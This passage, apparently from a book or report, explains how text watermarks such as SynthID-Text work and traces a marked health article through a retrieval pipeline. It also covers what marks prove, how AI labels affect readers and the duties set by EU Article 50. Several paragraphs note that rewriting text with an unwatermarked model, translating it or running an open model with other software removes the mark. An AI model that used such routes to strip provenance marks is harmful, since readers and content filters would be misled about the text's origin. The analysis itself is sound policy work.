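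SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, uses a tournament instead of a list of favoured tokens. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses the key to give each one random scores. It then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, keeping the higher-scoring one each time, and adds the final winner to the text. The detector looks for unusually high scores. Because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities, the method can be set up so that, averaged over many keys, each token appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark. Adding a fixed bonus to favoured tokens, by contrast, always shifts the model's choices a little.

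Both methods need the model to have a real choice of next token. In one round of a tournament, two candidates each score 0 or 1 at random. If they are different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 three quarters of the time, and the detector finds this surplus over the one half expected in unmarked text. If they are the same token, there is no surplus. When a model copies Boeing's costs from a filing, there should be only one right continuation, so the figure can carry almost no mark. Google warns that SynthID-Text works less well on factual answers. Watermarks are therefore weakest in the names, figures and quotations where the errors in these trust chains did the most damage.

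### A marked article on its way to a reader

Suppose that in 2027 a health website has a chatbot write an 800-token article about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, and has an image generator make a photograph of pink eyelids. The providers of both tools follow the code.

1. **Chatbot to website.** The text has a strong watermark. If 65% of its tokens are favoured, z is 8.5. The picture has a manifest and a watermark of its own.
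2. **Website to the public.** The website's software shrinks the picture and drops the manifest. The text keeps its watermark because the words haven't changed. Since the article concerns public health, the website must label it unless someone has reviewed it, but in this example it neither reviews nor labels it.
3. **Web page to retriever.** An answer service finds the article and cuts it into eight passages of 100 tokens. Each still has about 65% favoured tokens, but z for a single passage is only 3.0.
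4. **Retriever to answering model.** The model reads one passage and writes a short answer in its own words. Those words have no connection with the first chatbot's key, so the article's watermark is gone.
5. **Answer to reader.** If the answer is over 200 tokens, it has the answer service's own watermark. The reader can find out that an AI system wrote the answer, which she already knew, but not that one also wrote the source.

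The best place to check for the mark is step 3, before the service splits the page into passages, because a detector that tested only single passages would discard most of the evidence. The service could store the result with the page's address, outside the model, as the software in the records chapter could store a claim's history. It could then label the cited page as machine-written for the reader.

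The code's commitment to keep existing marks doesn't help here, because it covers metadata and the website's copy of the text has none. A translation would also have removed the watermark, because it replaces the original words, and the translating system has no duty to mark the result. In tests, text watermarks tend to survive cropping and small edits, weaken under paraphrase and mostly vanish when a model rewrites or translates the whole text.

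It is unclear whether any answer service uses marks to choose or rank its sources. Google's search engine shows Content Credentials to people who look up the origin of an image, but this doesn't filter what a model reads. The Commission lists search engines among those who should benefit from marks, but Article 50 doesn't require retrievers to look for them.

### What a consumer can conclude from a mark

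A mark is evidence about who or what produced a text, so it belongs in the provenance part of a record and shouldn't change the support status. A machine-written page about a real core update may be accurate, and Germain wrote his false hot-dog ranking himself.

A reasonable rule would be to look for independent support before using a claim from a marked page, and not to count another marked page as support. Perplexity cited two machine-written articles for the "Perspectives" update, and this rule would have caught the error if both had been marked. The rule can wrongly exclude good support, because two models may have worked from separate, reliable sources. It also misses text that a person copied from a chatbot and reworded.

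The visible label is more useful than the hidden watermark for telling whether someone has reviewed an AI-written article, at least where publishers follow the law. An editor who fact-checks such an article can publish it without a label, but the provider's watermark stays in the text, so a detector gives the same result for checked and unchecked articles. If a page on a matter of public interest has a watermark but no label, its publisher is in effect claiming that someone has reviewed it. Nobody has to publish what the reviewer checked, though, so a program that treated the missing label as confirmation would be trusting the publisher's word.

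The absence of a mark does little to prove that a person wrote a text. The text may come from before August 2026, from a provider that ignores the law or from a privately run model. It may be too short to carry a detectable mark, or someone may have removed the mark by rewriting it. Suppose half of all pages on a subject are machine-written, 40% of those still have a detectable mark, and no human-written page has one. Of 100 pages, 20 are marked. The other 80 are 50 human-written pages and 30 machine-written ones, so an unmarked page has a 37.5% chance of being machine-written. If 90% of the machine-written pages still had a detectable mark, the chance would be about 9%.

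People can also add a mark in order to mislead. Someone who wants to discredit a true statement could have a chatbot restate it so that it tests positive for the mark. A manifest from a camera proves at most that the camera took the picture, which may be a photo of a screen.

### How labels affect readers

People see labels at the end of the chain, where they decide what to believe. Experimenters have tested labels mostly on news headlines. They usually find that people rate a headline as less accurate and are less willing to share it when it has an AI label, whether the headline is true or false. The effect tends to be smaller than that of labeling the headline false.

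Such a label makes readers more cautious but no better at telling true from false. Whether that helps depends on how many of the labelled articles are true. Suppose a label lowers belief in every article by 10 percentage points. If 80 of 100 labelled articles are true, the average reader believes two fewer false articles and eight fewer true ones. If 80 are false, those numbers are reversed.

Part of the distrust seems to come from readers assuming that a machine wrote the whole article without supervision. This assumption may become more accurate under Article 50, which requires publishers to label text only if nobody has properly reviewed it. But readers may also start to assume that unlabelled articles have been checked. Similarly, in experiments with fact-checkers' warnings, people found false headlines without a warning more believable when other headlines had one.

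Massin (2026) raises a related objection on behalf of Google in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warning that many overlapping AI labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to find the context they need. Google signed the code anyway. The company has an interest in lighter regulation, but the same problem is likely in a clinic where every note says "drafted by AI". The objection applies less to hidden marks, because software can read any number of them.

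### Filtering, tracing and training data

Marks have uses that don't depend on readers. A retriever could limit how many machine-written pages it passes to the answering model, or apply stricter rules to them in a data void. It could recognize Grokipedia by name, but it would need marks to identify the thousands of smaller sites that nobody has listed.

Marks could also help people trace an error. Ray had only the style of the two agency articles to judge that they were AI-generated. If both had tested positive with the same provider's detector, she would have had much better evidence, and a reason to suspect that one model had made up what both reported. The trace would probably have ended at the provider, because under the guidelines companies should not process information about the person who created the content in order to mark it.

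Developers also benefit from marks, which can help them keep AI-generated content out of their training data. Models trained largely on earlier models' output tend to get worse and can inherit particular errors. A developer can exclude pages that carry its own watermark, and shared detectors would let it exclude competitors' output too. But transcripts are exempt from marking, so a developer who gathered Whisper's transcripts from the web could not use marks to remove the sentences that nobody had spoken.

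The most serious objection is that the people who most need watching can avoid the marks. A text watermark is normally added by the software that picks the tokens, so anyone who downloads an open model can avoid the watermark by running the model with different software. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but the guidelines only encourage those who publish a model by itself to build marking in. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, said the code's second draft needed strengthening in four areas: open models, privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain and public reporting.

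WITNESS objected that the draft code addressed privacy risks for watermarks and logging but not for signed metadata, the main way to comply. A signed history could expose somebody who filmed an abuse and edited the video. Under the final code, signatories are to keep sensitive details out of the optional, richer metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. That lowers the risk but also removes details an investigator might have used to trace an error to its source.

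Marks can still be useful against carelessness. The agencies that published the "Perspectives" articles had no evident wish to deceive, and ordinary publishers who paste in a chatbot's text have little reason to remove a watermark they can't see. They would have a reason if search engines began to rank marked pages lower, and rewriting the text once with a model that doesn't add watermarks might be enough to remove the mark.
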